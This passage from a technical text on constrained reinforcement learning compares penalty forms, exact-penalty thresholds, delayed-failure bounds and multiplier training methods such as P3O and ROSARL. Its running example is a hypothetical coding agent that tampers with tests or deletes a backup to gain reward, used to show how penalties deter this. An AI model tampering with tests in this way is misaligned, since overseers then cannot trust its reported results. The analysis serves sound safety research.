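Some reinforcement learning papers nevertheless state that the two problems have the same solutions when κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) state the theorem this way in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the training algorithm P3O, although their main text says that κ must be larger than the largest multiplier. They first show that every constrained optimum is also optimal under the penalty, which is true even at equality. They then assume that some policy outside the budget is optimal under the penalty,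 and claim a contradiction. But every inequality in that step allows equality, so at κ = λ* the step shows only that the policies tie. The proof works if κ is strictly larger, because the last inequality is then strict. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) repeat the "at least" version in *SafeRL-Kit*, a software toolkit for autonomous driving.

The slip is harmless if a designer picks a weight well above λ*, but it would mislead one who estimates λ* carefully and then uses the estimate as the weight.

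If several values of λ* are valid, κ only has to be above the smallest, because the proof works for each of them. With half the tasks hard and half easy, and a budget of 0.5, the valid multipliers ran from 0.3 to 0.9, and the weight on a linear penalty had to lie between those values. The weight on a hinge penalty only has to be above 0.3, so 6 works as well as 0.4.

A hinge penalty with too small a weight can fail badly. With the same tasks and a budget of 0.1, λ* is 0.9. If the designer sets κ = 0.5, the agent still gains 0.4 by tampering on each additional hard task, so it tampers on all of them. It therefore tampers on half of all tasks, five times the budget.

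### Hinge, quadratic and barrier penalties

The hinge has a corner at the budget. With κ = 6, the slope of H in the coding example jumps from 0.6 to −5.4 at x = 0.1. Many optimisation methods work better on smooth functions, and a quadratic penalty is smooth. It subtracts ρ/2 times the squared excess, where ρ is its weight. Above the budget, the agent's objective is

0.4 + 0.6x − (ρ/2)(x − 0.1)²

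Its slope is 0.6 − ρ(x − 0.1), which is zero at x = 0.1 + 0.6/ρ. The best share of tampering is therefore 0.2 when ρ = 6, 0.11 when ρ = 60 and 0.101 when ρ = 600. No finite ρ gives 0.1, because the gain from a small enough excess is always larger than the penalty. At ρ = 60, for example, an excess of 0.001 gains the agent 0.0006 and adds a penalty of only 0.00003. The agent tampers more until the added penalty for a little more tampering equals the added gain. At that point ρ times the excess is 0.6, so a designer can estimate the multiplier by calculating this product.

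A logarithmic barrier keeps the agent within the budget by adding μ ln(0.1 − x) to the reward, a term that falls to minus infinity as x approaches 0.1 from below. The slope is then 0.6 − μ/(0.1 − x), so the best share is 0.1 − μ/0.6. With μ = 0.006 this is 0.09, and with μ = 0.0006 it is 0.099. The agent always leaves part of the budget unused, and its share approaches the constrained optimum of 0.1 only as μ goes to zero.

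| Penalty | Subtracted from reward | Best share of tampering (x) | Weight that brings x within 0.001 of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | λx | 1 if λ < 0.6, 0 if λ > 0.6 | none |
| Hinge | κ max(0, x − 0.1) | 0.1 if κ > 0.6 | any κ above 0.6 |
| Quadratic | (ρ/2) max(0, x − 0.1)² | 0.1 + 0.6/ρ (if ρ > 0.67) | ρ of 600 or more |
| Logarithmic barrier | −μ ln(0.1 − x) | 0.1 − μ/0.6 (if μ < 0.06) | μ of 0.0006 or less |

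A barrier method must also start from a policy strictly inside the budget. Zhang and colleagues object to an earlier barrier-based algorithm on these grounds, since an untrained agent may begin outside the budget and then need a separate recovery procedure. A barrier can't be used for a zero-tolerance constraint, because no policy has a cost below zero, so the logarithm is undefined for every policy.

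Large quadratic weights make training harder. At ρ = 600, the penalty for tampering on every task is 243, while the reward is never above 1. The penalty's slope there is 540 and the reward's is 0.6, so a gradient method has to take very small steps to stay stable. A hinge penalty of weight 1 never has a slope above 1. Large weights also amplify estimation errors. P3O estimates its objective from situations that the previous policy encountered, and in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the worst-case bound on the resulting error grows in proportion to κ. A penalty that is exact only at an infinite weight would make that bound infinite.

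A large penalty weight slowed training in an experiment by Wolf and colleagues. Their agent had to spread its visits over a grid as evenly as possible while mostly avoiding four holes, and they used a quadratic penalty to enforce this limit. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further hardly changed the final policy. But training took about 2,200 epochs at a weight of 0.005 and about 10,000 at a weight of 100. Their theory requires a weight that grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error, though they found such large weights unnecessary in practice.

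The choice between hinge and quadratic also depends on whether the rest of the problem is smooth. For a broad class of non-smooth problems, Wolf and colleagues bound the number of gradient evaluations by roughly ε⁻³ with a hinge penalty and ε⁻⁶ with a quadratic one. For ten times more accuracy, the bound grows by a factor of about 1,000 with the hinge and a million with the quadratic. For smooth problems, the quadratic penalty keeps the objective smooth, and their bound for it improves to roughly ε⁻². These are upper limits, so actual training may need far fewer evaluations.

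A designer can also combine a quadratic term with a multiplier. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps a Lagrange multiplier in the objective and adds a squared hinge that strengthens the correction when the agent exceeds its budget. The paper proves that the added term leaves the solutions of the first-order optimality conditions unchanged, since the term and its slope are both zero wherever the agent meets the constraint. In the coding example, a multiplier of 0.6 already cancels the gain from tampering, so even a small quadratic term makes every x above 0.1 worse than x = 0.1. However, all shares from 0 to 0.1 still tie at that fixed multiplier. A hinge penalty on its own avoids this tie because it leaves the reward unchanged below the budget, so the agent prefers to use the whole budget.

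### When no finite weight exists

For a hinge penalty to be exact, no policy outside the budget may gain more than it pays. A violating policy gains J_r(π) − P(d) over the constrained optimum and pays κ v(π), so κ has to be larger than the ratio

(J_r(π) − P(d)) / v(π)

for every such policy. A finite weight fails if this ratio has no upper limit.

Suppose the budget is zero and the gain from tampering is 0.6√x instead of 0.6x. The ratio is then 0.6√x / x = 0.6/√x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. With a zero budget the hinge is the same as a linear penalty λ, and the agent maximises

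0.4 + 0.6√x − λx

The slope is 0.3/√x − λ, so the best share is x = (0.3/λ)². This is 25% at λ = 0.6, 1% at λ = 3 and 0.01% at λ = 30. The designer can make the share as small as they like by raising λ, but no finite λ makes it zero.

A zero duality gap does not by itself guarantee an exact penalty. This problem has no gap, but its dual function, 0.4 + 0.09/λ for λ of at least 0.3, approaches the constrained optimum of 0.4 as λ grows without reaching it, so no finite λ* exists. The best reward with a tampering budget d is P(d) = 0.4 + 0.6√d, which has infinite slope at d = 0 but finite slope at any positive budget. If the designer allows 1% tampering, λ* = 3, and a hinge penalty of any weight above 3 is exact.

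Square roots like this can come from the way a designer measures cost. Suppose an agent can weaken a fraction y of the checks in a test file. This raises its expected reward by 0.6y, and the designer records the cost as y². The gain is then 0.6 times the square root of the cost. A linear penalty on this cost is quadratic in y, so no finite weight brings y to zero. If the designer instead counts each weakened check as one violation, the cost is proportional to y, and a penalty above 0.6 per unit of y is exact.

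Optimisation theory excludes such cases with *constraint qualifications*, which require, roughly, that a linear approximation of the constraints near the solution describes the feasible region correctly. The approximation fails for the rule y² ≤ 0 at y = 0, because y² has zero slope there and so the linear version allows any change in y. Han and Mangasarian show that a strict local optimum has exact penalties at a finite weight if it satisfies a constraint qualification or a certain condition on curvature. This result is local, so it guarantees that the right policy is the best one in its neighbourhood under the penalty, but a very different policy might still do better.

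For a finite weight to be enough, the gain from exceeding the budget must shrink at least in proportion to the excess. This condition is usually called *calmness*. If the reward is also bounded, the ratio of gain to excess stays finite, because a large excess can gain at most the whole range of the reward.

Calmness can hold even when no multiplier closes the duality gap. Suppose the designer allows only deterministic policies and sets d = 0.1, so the coding agent must choose between x = 0 and x = 1. The constrained optimum is x = 0, with a reward of 0.40, but the Lagrangian's lowest bound is still 0.46, a gap of 0.06. Choosing x = 1 adds 0.6 to the reward but exceeds the budget by 0.9, so a hinge penalty with any weight above 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 makes x = 0 the only best choice. Exact penalties therefore work for some problems where multipliers do not, and Burke uses them as the starting point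 for the general theory of constrained optimisation in finite dimensions.

The square-root problem cannot arise for agents that maximise expected reward over finitely many states and actions. In their linear programme, P(d) consists of finitely many straight segments, none of them vertical, and the slope of the steepest one bounds λ*. In the coding example, tampering gains at most 1 on any task, so a penalty above 1 per tampered task is enough whatever the mix of tasks.

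Objectives that include entropy are an exception. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and designers often add it to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. As the probability of a forbidden action rises from zero, entropy at first rises infinitely steeply. Suppose the coding agent's reward includes 0.1 times the entropy of its choice between tampering and honest work. Under a linear penalty of 1, the optimal policy tampers about 1.8% of the time, and under a penalty of 2, less than one time in a million. This rate falls much faster than in the square-root example, but it is never exactly zero. Wolf and colleagues, who maximise entropy, note that with linear constraints a single feasible policy is enough for strong duality. That rule also requires the objective to have a finite slope, so it doesn't guarantee a finite multiplier when an entropy-maximising agent has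 a budget of zero.

### A hinge on an average is not a per-step reward

A linear penalty can be included in the reward at every step. But the hinge penalty depends on the policy's average cost over all episodes, so a single step or episode isn't enough to tell whether the agent has exceeded its budget.

While the average cost is below the budget d, the hinge penalty has no effect and training follows the gradient of J_r alone. Above the budget, it follows the gradient of J_r − κJ_c. The hinge therefore acts like a linear penalty of weight κ that applies only when the average cost exceeds d.

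In the coding example with κ = 6 and a step size of 0.01, each update raises x by 0.006 while the penalty is off and lowers it by 0.054 while it is on. The share of tampering moves back and forth between roughly 0.05 and 0.11. The penalty is on for about one update in ten, so its average weight is about 0.6, the value of λ*. Smaller steps would narrow the range.

A designer can easily turn this penalty into a different one by accident, by applying the hinge to each task separately. With d still at 0.1, an honest task has no excess and a tampered task has an excess of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The average penalty is then 0.9κx, which is linear again. The agent tampers on every task when κ is below 0.67 and on none when κ is above it, and no weight makes it tamper on just 10%.

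With longer episodes, a hinge on each episode enforces a stricter rule than a hinge on the average. The agent in the earlier example tampers on all twenty tasks in one project out of twenty, with a budget of one violation per project. It averages one violation per project, which is within the budget, so a hinge on the average gives no penalty. A hinge on each project penalises the 19 excess violations in that one project, for an average penalty of 0.95κ per project. The designer may well want this, but then the requirement is a limit in every episode.

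The algorithm in *SafeRL-Kit* applies the hinge to each state. A neural network called a critic estimates the future cost from the current state and action, and the training objective penalises any amount by which this estimate exceeds a limit. The agent therefore cannot offset high expected cost in one state with low expected cost in another. This suits driving, where the toolkit aims for no violations, but it would be too strict for a constraint that limits only average cost.

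A hinge on the average also has to rely on a noisy estimate of that average. Suppose the coding agent tampers on 8% of tasks and training measures its behaviour on batches of 50. The agent is within its budget of 10%, yet about a fifth of the batches contain six or more tampered tasks and trigger the penalty. At exactly 10%, the true excess is zero, but the measured excess averages about 0.017 because batches below the budget don't offset those above it.

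This noise makes the size of κ matter again. If the designer computes the hinge from each batch and trains the agent to maximise the average result, the best share of tampering depends on both the weight and the batch size:

| Tasks per batch | Best share with κ = 0.8 | Best share with κ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 5,000 | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Exact average | 10% | 10% |

With small batches, a weight only slightly above λ* leaves the agent over its budget, and a large weight makes it too cautious. Belouadah and colleagues report that penalty methods in general either persistently violate the constraint or become overly conservative unless the designer tunes the weight carefully. Noise in the measured average may be one cause of this pattern.

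The quadratic penalty has the same difficulty, since its gradient multiplies the size of the excess by the slope of the cost, and training has to estimate both. Wolf and colleagues use a whole batch to estimate how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, and from this they compute a temporary reward for every step. The algorithm applies the same temporary reward to all episodes in the batch and recomputes it after each update. For a hinge, the temporary reward would be r − κc when the batch is over budget and r when it is not. Using the same batch to compute the reward and estimate the gradient biases the gradient, but the bias shrinks as the batch grows.

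None of this arises when the budget is zero and costs are never negative, because the hinge is then a linear penalty that training can apply at every step without knowing the average.

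## How large the penalty must be when consequences are delayed

In the coding example, where each task is a single choice, a penalty above 1 per tampered task was always enough to enforce a budget of zero. Longer tasks can require a much larger penalty because an agent may collect a reward now and fail much later.

Suppose a coding agent deletes the only backup of a database to free disk space. The deletion takes one step, and 50 steps later a scheduled migration wipes the live copy and tries to restore it from the backup. The designer penalises the loss of the data. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the penalty has a weight of 0.9^51, or about 0.0046, when the agent decides whether to delete the backup. A penalty of 100 then counts for only about 0.46, less than an immediate reward of 1.

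### The viability kernel

Massiani and colleagues work out how large a penalty must be in such cases. Their analysis relies on the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. Outside the kernel every policy eventually fails, although the agent may keep collecting rewards until then. In the example, the agent leaves the kernel when it deletes the backup. If it could still cancel the migration, it would stay inside the kernel until its last chance to cancel had passed.

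The kernel depends on how the environment responds to actions, not on the rewards. Designers of complicated systems rarely know exactly where it ends, but to use a failure penalty they only need to recognise a failure when it happens.

Let T be the longest time any policy can postpone failure once the agent is outside the kernel. The analysis assumes that T is finite, because otherwise there may be no sufficient penalty. For example, suppose an unsafe action gains 1 and the agent can then postpone failure for any number of steps. If it waits n steps, a penalty of p is discounted to pγ^(n+1), which falls below 1 for large enough n, whatever the value of p.

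In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, T is finite. If an agent could return to an earlier state without failing, it could repeat the loop forever, and that state would be inside the kernel. An agent outside the kernel therefore never revisits a state, and it must fail before it runs out of new ones. Models with continuous states may have no such limit. Massiani and colleagues mention a standard model of walking robots in which an unavoidable fall can take infinitely many steps, but argue that a finite limit better matches how real robots behave.

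### A sufficient penalty

By Theorem 2 in the same paper, there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every penalty above it, all optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe and solve the constrained problem. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards, a finite T and a starting state inside the kernel. The agent incurs the penalty p once, when it fails, and receives no reward afterwards.

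The proof compares the best that can follow from leaving the kernel with the worst that can follow from staying inside. It uses four more quantities:

- R_out, the highest reward for any step outside the kernel;
- R_leave, the highest reward for an action that leads outside the kernel;
- R_stay, the lowest reward for an action that leads to a state inside the kernel;
- V_worst, the value of the best safe policy in the viable state where that value is lowest.

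With non-negative rewards, an agent outside the kernel collects at most R_out on each of T + 1 steps, and its penalty has a weight of at least γ^T. Its value there is therefore at most

R_out (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) − pγ^T

An unsafe action earns at most R_leave plus γ times this amount. A safe action, followed by the best safe policy, earns at least R_stay + γV_worst. If the unsafe total is smaller, no optimal policy leaves the kernel. Solving for p gives the threshold:

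p* = [ R_out (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_worst ] / γ^T

The term with R_out is the most reward the agent can collect between leaving the kernel and failing. The difference R_leave − R_stay is the largest immediate advantage of an unsafe action, and the formula divides it by γ because the agent receives it one step earlier. V_worst lowers the threshold, since an agent that fails gives up what it could have earned safely. Dividing everything by γ^T offsets the discounting of the delayed penalty.

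Suppose we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, R_out and R_leave are 1, while R_stay and V_worst are 0. With γ = 0.9 and T = 10, the agent can collect 6.86 outside the kernel, and the immediate advantage adds 1.11. Dividing the total, 7.97, by 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349 gives a threshold of 22.9.

| Longest delay before failure (T) | Threshold at γ = 0.9 | Threshold at γ = 0.99 | Limit without discounting |
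|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 steps | 22.9 | 12.7 | 12 |
| 50 steps | 2,147 | 68 | 52 |

Without discounting, the threshold grows by 1 for each step of delay, because the agent can collect one more reward before it fails. At γ = 0.9 and long delays, the threshold doubles about every 6.6 steps. Almost all of the threshold of 2,147 comes from discounting, since the agent can collect a total reward of only about 11.

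As in the single-choice case, penalties above the threshold do no harm in theory, because the optimal policies never incur them. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can still cause numerical problems and poor exploration when an algorithm has to learn the policy.

### Why a smaller penalty may be enough

The formula gives a penalty that is sufficient but not always the smallest that would work. It assumes that the agent earns the maximum reward on every step before it fails and would earn nothing by acting safely. If the unsafe action gains 1 and the agent earns nothing afterwards, the penalty only has to exceed 1/γ^(T+1). At γ = 0.9, this threshold is 1.1 with no delay, 3.2 with a 10-step delay and 216 with a 50-step delay. For the 50-step delay, the formula gives 2,147.

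Rewards for safe steps lower the threshold further. If every safe step earns at least 0.5, V_worst is 5 at γ = 0.9, and the threshold for T = 10 falls from 22.9 to 6.9. For T = 0 the threshold becomes negative, so the agent would avoid failure even without a penalty, because failing ends the episode and the agent loses all later rewards.

That deterrent disappears if the agent can carry on after failing. Massiani and colleagues note that their theorem extends to this case with a higher threshold. If the agent can earn up to 1 per step forever after the failure and is penalised only once, every figure in the γ = 0.9 column rises by 9, so the threshold for an immediate failure goes from 2.1 to 11.1. This matters for coding agents, which can often keep collecting reward after breaking a rule.

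In some environments the formula gives exactly the smallest penalty that works. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf earns −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it earns +1 per unit of time until it hits the ground. Time is continuous, and a reward t units in the future is weighted by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ means a more patient agent. In their plots, driving the length of the shelf takes 5 units of time. With τ = 1, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit and 39 if it lasts 3.

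More patience does not always reduce the threshold. For a fall of 1 unit, the threshold is 59 at τ = 0.2, 4.4 at τ = 1 and 5.4 at τ = 10. An impatient robot gives little weight to the penalty because it comes only after the fall. A very patient robot gives nearly full weight to the penalty, but also to the long drive, which lowers its reward by up to 5.

### Reducing the gain and the delay

A designer can often change the rewards more easily than the environment. Massiani and colleagues compare several rewards for a simulated satellite that should settle at a certain height and fails if it crashes or moves out of radio range. When the satellite earned 1 for being at rest at that height and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 for being near that height at any speed, the threshold was 111, because it could earn rewards while moving too fast to avoid failure. Another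 version gave no positive rewards, and gave negative rewards for high speed and for using the thruster. Staying safe could then mean collecting more negative rewards, and the penalty had to be at least 136.

The same problem can arise with the deleted backup. An agent rewarded for free disk space at every step collects that reward for 50 steps before the data is lost. If the designer gives the reward only after a successful migration, the agent gains nothing by deleting the backup, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

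The designer can also penalise an earlier event. Massiani and colleagues recommend this when two events outside the kernel are causally linked, and connect it with the engineering maxim "fail fast". A penalty for deleting the only backup comes 50 steps earlier than one for losing the data, which reduces the worst-case threshold from 2,147 to 2.1. However, penalising the earlier event changes the rule unless that event makes failure unavoidable. If the agent could create a new backup before the migration, a penalty for every deletion would also forbid a safe way to free disk space.

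### Charging for every step after a failure

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar threshold for an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. They also assume deterministic dynamics and a limit on how long failure can take once it is unavoidable. For a car, this limit is roughly the time it needs to stop. After a failure, the agent in their analysis stays in the failed state and earns −C at every step, forever. If failure comes at most H steps after the unsafe action, a sufficient charge is

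C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards. To compare this with a single penalty, we have to add up all the charges, which gives C/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are 1.1, 21.9 and 2,145.9 for the three delays in the table. Each is exactly 1 below the corresponding threshold from Massiani and colleagues, who allow the agent to earn one more reward on the step at which it fails.

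These totals count H from the unsafe action. The published assumption counts it from the resulting state, one step later, but the proof omits this extra step. With H = 10 and γ = 0.9, the published formula gives a total of 18.7, but the worst case requires 21.9. For example, C = 2 satisfies the published condition. But an agent that receives 1 on the unsafe step and on each of the next ten, and then −2 per step forever, still has a total value of about 0.59, so it would prefer this to a safe policy that earns nothing. Replacing H with H + 1 in the formula corrects the error.

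Thomas and colleagues also extend the result to imperfect models. For each state and action, their model predicts a set of possible next states, which must include the true one. The agent assumes the worst of these will happen. If some action still has a predicted value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the lowest value that permanently safe behaviour can have, the action with the highest predicted value is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the sets may have to be so large that no action passes this test. Planning for the worst case also hampered exploration, so the paper's training algorithm averages over several models instead, and the guarantee does not strictly cover it.

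### When actions only partly control the outcome

In a random environment, an unsafe action may lead to failure only some of the time, and the delay before failure may have no upper limit. A finite penalty can still be enough. Suppose an unsafe action earns 1 and leads to a state that the agent cannot leave safely. Each further step earns 1 and has a 1% chance of ending in failure. With γ = 0.9 and a safe alternative worth 0, the penalty must exceed about 125. If the chance of failure is 0.1% per step, the penalty must exceed about 1,236.

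There may also be no policy that avoids failure with certainty, in which case a zero-tolerance constraint is impossible to satisfy. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to carry over to random environments if some states allow the agent to avoid failure whatever the disturbances. Where no such states exist, they suggest limiting the risk instead, and expect penalties to make the resulting policies worse.

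Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, take a different approach and define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Their *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe in this sense, whatever the rewards of the task. An earlier version of their theory gave it a formula:

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

Here C is the environment's controllability, not the charge per step in the previous formula. Controllability is the smallest non-zero difference between two deterministic policies in the probability of ending safely. The diameter D is the longest expected episode length over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. R_min and R_max are the lower and upper bounds on the task's undiscounted rewards.

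If zero lies within the range of rewards, the formula gives a sufficient penalty. Episodes last at most D steps on average, so a less safe policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D over a safer one. Its probability of reaching an unsafe state is also at least C higher, so it loses at least C times the penalty in expectation. When the penalty is above the formula's value, this loss is larger than the most the agent can gain.

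A simple example has four states in a row: a hazard, A, B and a goal. The agent starts at A and can move left or right. A move into the hazard earns −p, and every other move earns −1, including the one that reaches the goal. Rewards in this environment may range from −1 to 0. The longest routes, from A to the goal and from B to the hazard, take two steps, so D = 2. The agent determines the outcome completely, so C = 1, and the formula gives a penalty of 2. This is exactly right for an agent at A, which earns −2 by going to the goal and −p by stepping into the hazard.

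The earlier version also claimed that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task, which is false if the goal is nearer than the hazard. Suppose the agent starts at B instead, and can't turn back once it has moved left to A. The longest route still takes two steps and the agent still controls the outcome, so the formula again gives 2. But the agent earns −1 by moving right to the goal and −1 − p by going left to the hazard, so any penalty above zero is enough. Other tasks with rewards in the same range may need a larger penalty, but a penalty above 1 is enough even for the one that most favours the hazard, which gives 0 for the step left and −1 for reaching the goal.

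The 2024 version replaces the exact formula for the Minmax penalty with lower and upper bounds based on D and C, and adds that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard. A designer can therefore use the original formula to set a sufficient penalty, but can't conclude that a smaller one would fail.

When the agent has less control over the outcome, the required penalty can be much larger. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a direct route or a detour. The direct route takes one step and ends in a hazard 20% of the time. The detour takes two steps and has a 10% risk, all of it on the second step. Each step earns −1 unless it ends in the hazard, which again earns −p. The direct route is worth −0.8 − 0.2p and the detour −1.9 − 0.1p, so the agent takes the detour only if p is above 11. The formula gives 2/0.1 = 20, and the worst task with rewards between −1 and 0 requires a penalty of 19.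 If the direct route's risk were 10.1%, the threshold for the original task would rise from 11 to 1,001.

A penalty of that size may not be what the designer wants, because it makes the agent give up almost any amount of reward to reduce risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If some risk is unavoidable, an average budget may match the designer's intentions better, although a fixed penalty generally can't enforce one.

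A later paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), avoids estimating D and C. The agent records the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty. This difference reflects how much reward is at stake, but the penalty is not separately adjusted for controllability. In the example with the 20% risk, if the agent's estimates are accurate and a finished episode has a value of 0, the penalty settles at 1, and the threshold is 11. If the agent subtracts the penalty from the usual −1 instead of replacing the −1, the penalty settles at 1.25, and the threshold is 10. Both penalties are below their thresholds, so the optimal policy still takes the riskier route.

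## Training with penalties: fixed weights and adaptive multipliers

The thresholds derived so far apply to an agent that has found the best policy under its penalised reward. Training starts from a poor policy and improves it in small steps, each based on a noisy sample of behaviour. An agent can therefore fail to learn its task under a penalty that is exact in theory. A training method can also keep violations within the budget on average without settling on a policy that stays within it.

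### A fixed weight

With a fixed linear weight λ, each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy on a batch of tasks and record the reward r and cost c of every step.
2. Replace each reward with r − λc.
3. Change the policy slightly, so that actions with above-average penalised totals become more likely.

None of these steps uses the budget d. If the trained agent exceeds it, the designer has to pick another weight and train again.

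When the budget is zero, every weight above the threshold has the same optimal policies, but a very large weight makes learning harder. Suppose the coding agent still tampers on 1% of its tasks while it explores. Its test results are 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. With a weight of 100, the penalty has a standard deviation of about 10. Estimating the average penalty as precisely as the average test result would therefore take about 400 times as many tasks. In an ordinary batch, the few penalised tasks obscure most of the information about which fixes work.

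A large weight can also teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose an inexperienced agent passes 40% of the tasks it attempts but accidentally overwrites a test file in 5% of attempts, and it can decline a task for a reward of 0. With a weight of λ, an attempt is worth 0.4 − 0.05λ on average, which is negative when λ is above 8. With practice the agent would stop having accidents, and an attempt would be worth 0.4 whatever the weight, but an agent that declines every task gets no practice. The best policy is the same at a weight of 2 as at a weight of 100, but at 100 the agent will probably start declining every task before it finds that policy.

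Something similar may have happened to the cheetah-like robot that stopped doing its task when Tessler and colleagues penalised motor torque with a weight of 0.1. At a weight of 100 its reward was −2.4, no better than at 0.1. A weight of 100 cut their humanoid robot's reward from 617.1 to 119.4, and the robot used more torque (30.5%) than with no penalty (28.6%). So when learning breaks down, a larger weight doesn't even guarantee fewer violations.

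*ROSARL* measured the trade-off in a small grid, where an agent had to walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and replaced its chosen action with a random one a quarter of the time. They varied the lava penalty from 0 to 5 and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. With small penalties the agent kept ending up in the lava, and with large ones it took longer to converge. The penalty that their algorithm derives from the agent's value estimates gave a good balance between avoiding lava and converging quickly.

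### Raising and lowering the weight during training

A designer can let the training process find the weight. The simplest method, multiplier ascent, repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy for a while on r − λc.
2. Measure its average cost J_c.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the budget and lower it if the cost is below, using the update λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).

The dual step size η sets how fast λ changes, and λ usually starts at or near zero. A fixed weight is the special case η = 0.

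If training finds the best policy for each λ before the next update, the coding agent with d = 0.1 and η = 0.8 tampers on every task when λ is below 0.6 and on none when λ is above 0.6.

| Update | λ | Share of tampering (x) | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.72 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1 | +0.72 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 5 to 12 | 1.20, falling to 0.64 | 0 | −0.08 each time |
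| 13 | 0.56 | 1 | +0.72 |

From update 3 onwards, the pattern repeats every ten updates. The agent tampers at every opportunity in one update and never in the other nine, so its average tampering rate is exactly 10%. A smaller η would keep λ closer to 0.6, but the policy would still jump between always tampering and never tampering.

The average comes out right because λ records the accumulated excess. Each update adds at least η(J_c − d) to λ. Adding up K updates and rearranging gives

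average excess over K updates ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as training goes on. In the example λ never exceeds 1.28, so after 100 updates the average excess is at most 0.016.

But the designer deploys only one of these policies. If training stops at update 13, the deployed agent tampers on every task, although the average over training is close to the budget. If it stops one update earlier, the agent never tampers and leaves the whole budget unused. To get a 10% tampering rate from the saved policies, the designer could pick one at random at the start of each episode.

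With a budget of zero, the measured excess can't be negative, so λ never falls and the oscillation disappears. In the example, the first update takes λ from 0 to 0.8, the agent stops tampering, and λ stays at 0.8. Multiplier ascent then amounts to a search for a large enough fixed weight. But if exploration keeps the agent tampering on 1% of tasks, λ rises by 0.008 per update and passes 80 after 10,000 updates, which brings back the problems of an oversized weight. Tessler and colleagues allow for a cap on λ.

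### Damping the oscillation

Training usually changes the policy gradually, so the share of tampering oscillates smoothly instead of jumping. Suppose each update moves this share, x, by 0.1 times the slope of the Lagrangian, so that x becomes x + 0.1(0.6 − λ), and let η = 0.1. The agent starts at x = 0.2 with λ = 0.6. Because x is above the budget, λ starts to rise. By the time x has fallen to the budget of 0.1, λ has reached about 0.7, so x keeps falling. It swings between about 0 and 0.2, completing a cycle every 63 updates, and never settles. Belouadah and colleagues call the delay behind such swings "dual lag".

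Proportional-integral control reduces the delay by making λ respond to the current excess as well as the accumulated one:

λ = max(0, I + K(J_c − d))

Here, I is the running total that multiplier ascent would use, and the gain K sets the strength of the immediate response. With K = 2 and the same starting point, λ jumps to about 0.8 at once, then falls as x approaches the budget, which slows x down. The share reaches 10% after nine updates, dips to 8.6%, and is back at 9.9% after 60. Control engineers often add a third term for how fast the excess is changing, which gives PID control.

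With damping, training can settle on a policy that a fixed weight of λ* could not select. When the weight is fixed at 0.6, every share of tampering x has the same penalised value, but with damping, λ equals 0.6 only when x is at the 10% budget. If x rises above 10%, λ rises immediately and pushes x back down.

The augmented Lagrangian method achieves the same by adding a quadratic term to the objective:

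J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) − (ρ/2)(J_c(π) − d)²

This form applies where λ + ρ(J_c − d) is at least zero. Where it is negative, the two penalty terms add up to a constant. After each round of training, the method adds ρ(J_c − d) to λ. With ρ = 6 and λ = 0, the coding agent's best share is 0.2. The update raises λ to 0.6, which makes a share of exactly 0.1 the only optimum. Because the multiplier removes the remaining error, ρ can stay small, whereas a quadratic penalty without a multiplier needed ρ = 600 to come within 0.001 of the budget.

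The slope of the augmented objective is the slope of the reward minus [λ + ρ(J_c − d)] times the slope of the cost. The bracketed weight has the same form as proportional-integral control with K = ρ. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, cite a proof that the two methods are equivalent.

CSPO, the algorithm of Belouadah and colleagues, fits the same pattern because its squared hinge also responds to the current excess. To avoid overshooting, CSPO corrects more gently when a small change in the network's parameters has a large effect on cost.

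### How P3O trains with a hinge

P3O replaces the adjustable multiplier with a hinge penalty of weight κ. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a single round of training can move the policy. Each round of P3O works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost. For each action, estimate how much more or less reward and cost it leads to than the policy's average from the same state.
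2. From these estimates, predict the excess cost of a slightly different policy, as the current excess plus the expected change.
3. Take gradient steps that raise the predicted reward minus κ times the predicted excess, counting a negative excess as zero.
4. Stop when the policy has moved a set distance, then start again with new data.

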